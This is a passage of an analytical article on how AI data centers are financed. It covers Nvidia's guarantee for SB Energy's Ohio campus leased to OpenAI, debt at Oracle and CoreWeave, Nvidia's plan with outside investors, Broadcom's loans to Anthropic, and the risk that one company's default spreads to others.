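Nvidia may be becoming more cautious about financing its customers. *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) cites a November Wall Street Journal report that Huang had begun to cut this financing and that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, would probably cut it further. Huang has since returned, but he had started the cuts himself. If they continue, Nvidia might not use its option to back the other eight Ohio buildings.

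Kress also said that Nvidia's guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) connects this condition to Ohio. The condition changes little there, because the contract already delays Nvidia's support until a building is ready. It could matter more to a neocloud that hoped to use a guarantee to get financing.

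### The debt behind OpenAI's other data centers

In November 2025 the Financial Times counted about $96 billion of debt connected with OpenAI's suppliers. Edwards gives the breakdown:

| Borrowers | Amount | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave | $30 billion | Already borrowed |
| Blue Owl and Crusoe, a data center developer | $28 billion | Already borrowed |
| Oracle, Vantage (another developer) and their banks | $38 billion | In talks |

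Only $58 billion of the total was existing debt. No later figure calculated the same way seems to be public, but the amount has almost certainly grown. For example, the $14 billion of notes for Oracle's Michigan campus came later.

If SB Energy borrowed 80% of the cost of all 17 Ohio buildings, it would owe about $126 billion, which could more than double the 2025 total.

Oracle takes more of the risk on its OpenAI sites than Nvidia does in Ohio. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent at sites such as the Michigan campus and would have to find another use for any chips it had bought. The landlord's lenders would lose money only if Oracle failed too. Nvidia's payments are capped, and it can ask SB Energy to find a new tenant first.

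Investors have become more worried about Oracle. The price of its credit default swaps, which insure against a default on its debt, was about 104 basis points in November 2025 and had roughly doubled by July 2026. Oracle therefore now has less room to take on another large project for OpenAI.

CoreWeave's finances were even tighter. In late 2025 it had about $14 billion of debt and $39.1 billion of future data center leases, compared with about $5 billion of expected revenue for the year. It was counting on a $56 billion backlog, part of it from OpenAI, to cover the difference. If OpenAI cut its payments, CoreWeave would still owe its lenders and landlords.

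### Nvidia's plan to use other investors' money

On 10 August 2026, a week before the Ohio announcement, Nvidia said it would work with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Roytburg (2026) reported that the money would come largely from outside investors, limiting Nvidia's own risk.

Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with the six firms, according to the announcement in StorageNewsletter (2026), but it has not raised the $500 billion. Such memorandums usually describe the parties' intentions without committing anyone to lend. Huang said that he had approached only those six firms and that none had refused (Gillespie, 2026), but an investment firm risks little by agreeing to explore an idea. No financing signed under the plan seems to have become public by early December.

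#### How much risk Nvidia would keep

Under the plan, the investors would lend against the computing equipment itself and decide on each project separately. In some cases, Nvidia might guarantee part of the equipment's future value, up to 25% of a project. Nvidia says this share is much smaller than in other arrangements.

Nvidia is right about the percentage, since Broadcom's $29 billion cap is about 83% of the cost of Anthropic's chips. But 25% of $500 billion is $125 billion, so if Nvidia gave every project the maximum support, it would owe more than the Ohio cap in the worst case. It probably won't support every project, and investing that much money would take years.

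Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) presents the plan as a sign that Nvidia won't finance the AI boom alone. That seems right, and the plan would make Nvidia's sales less circular if the investors risked their own money. But if Nvidia covered the first 25% of losses, investors could approve fairly weak projects and still expect to be repaid. They would have good reason to be careful if they lost money before Nvidia did.

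#### Whether chips are good security for a loan

A lender needs to know what the chips would be worth if a customer stopped paying. In support of the plan, Nvidia points out that customers still rent its A100 chip, introduced in 2020. It also says that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

These examples show that old chips can stay valuable while computing power is scarce, but not whether they would in a glut, when defaults would be most likely. A five-year loan reduces the lender's risk because the borrower repays most of it while the chips are fairly new.

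OpenAI would need a deal about as large as Anthropic's to fill the first 800 megawatts of the Ohio campus with chips. Filling the whole campus once would take eight to eleven deals of that size.

Nvidia's plan could supply the money, but it would increase Nvidia's risk at the same site. If Nvidia guaranteed 25% of a $175 billion chip purchase for the first nine buildings, it could owe another $44 billion. With the building guarantee, its maximum exposure at the site would be about $149 billion.

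### Paying with shareholders' money

A lab can also sell shares to pay for its computing power. Anthropic has done this more successfully than most companies. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to 董, and sold shares to the public in November.

By leasing the $35 billion of chips, Anthropic avoided spending more than half of its May funding round on about one gigawatt of computing power. It also avoided selling about 3.6% of the company to raise the money separately. In exchange, it pays interest of at most about $2 billion a year.

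Anthropic still needed credit from its suppliers despite its public offering. In August, Broadcom was in talks to raise more than $60 billion of debt to finance AI chips for Anthropic and others (Dina 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*). Anthropic later disclosed in its filing for the offering a loan of up to $42 billion from Broadcom.

The loan could create conflicts of interest, according to a filing described in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). As both supplier and lender, Broadcom might press Anthropic to keep using its chips even if a competitor's were better. If the loan is in addition to the June guarantee, Broadcom could have about $71 billion at stake in Anthropic, more than three times the cash it held in May.

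OpenAI would find it even harder to pay for the Ohio campus with shares alone. One generation of chips for the full campus would cost 23% to 30% of the company's value at the $1.25 trillion valuation it has been seeking, or 33% to 44% at the spring valuation. OpenAI wouldn't have to sell all those shares at once, and at a higher valuation it could sell a smaller stake. But it would need money for the next generation of chips a few years later.

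Selling shares is a more practical way to pay the rent. Even the full $20 billion a year would be less than 2% of the valuation OpenAI is seeking, though investors would probably pay much less per share in a year when revenue didn't cover the rent.

### How a default could spread

Many of the same companies appear in several of these deals. Apollo and Blackstone are financing Anthropic's chips and are also partners in Nvidia's plan. Google helps design those chips and supports the data center leases, and its parent, Alphabet, owns about 14% of Anthropic. Athene, an insurer owned by Apollo, bought some of the A2 notes, which exposes the insurance industry to part of the risk.

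If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a major customer and much of the value of its stake while paying Fluidstack's rent. Google might cope better than most guarantors, because it uses TPUs itself and could take over the computers as well as the buildings. Nvidia could use some of the space in Ohio, but it has no consumer or cloud business close to Google's size.

A general fall in demand for AI would be more dangerous than the failure of one lab. Nvidia and Broadcom could owe up to $147 billion combined on their guarantees, but they are unlikely to owe the maximum at the same time. Broadcom's exposure on the June deal should peak around 2027 or 2028, and Nvidia's in Ohio around 2030. Their other promises could change that, particularly if Broadcom finances many more gigawatts.

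The International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements have warned about such deals, while the rating agencies are less worried about individual guarantors. Both views could be right, because each guarantor might survive its own losses while lenders stopped funding new projects. SB Energy would then be in trouble, because it still has to borrow most of the money for the Ohio data center.

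### What is unusual about Ohio

A chipmaker guaranteeing buildings is less unusual than it sounds. Google designs AI chips and supports the rent at Anthropic's five sites, and Nvidia had guaranteed neocloud leases before Ohio. The size and length of the Ohio deal are harder to match:

| | Ohio, first nine buildings | Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 4.25 IT-GW | Just over 1 GW | 1.43 IT-GW |
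| First lease term | 20 years | 5 years | 10 years at Lake Mariner |
| Most the guarantor could owe | $105 billion | $29 billion, reportedly | Varies by site |
| Debt already arranged | None announced | $34.5 billion | $15.2 billion |

The 20-year term makes the Ohio leases much harder for lenders to assess. Anthropic's lenders have to judge whether Anthropic can pay until about 2032, while the last Ohio leases would end around 2052. Nvidia's guarantee reduces that problem only while it lasts.

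SB Energy has a tenant and a guarantor for the Ohio data center, but no lender has publicly agreed to finance the buildings. Anthropic's suppliers had signed lenders by the summer of 2026, so those deals show what interest rates investors accepted.

In Anthropic's chip deal, the owner and the junior lenders lose their money before Broadcom has to pay. SB Energy may be better protected in Ohio, which could help it find financing. Nvidia's payments there are capped at $105 billion, about a quarter more than the estimated cost of the nine buildings. If the undisclosed minimum values are close to that cap, the payments could cover the lenders and much of SB Energy's own investment.

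Such generous cover would give SB Energy less reason to worry about whether OpenAI could pay, at least once a building had opened.
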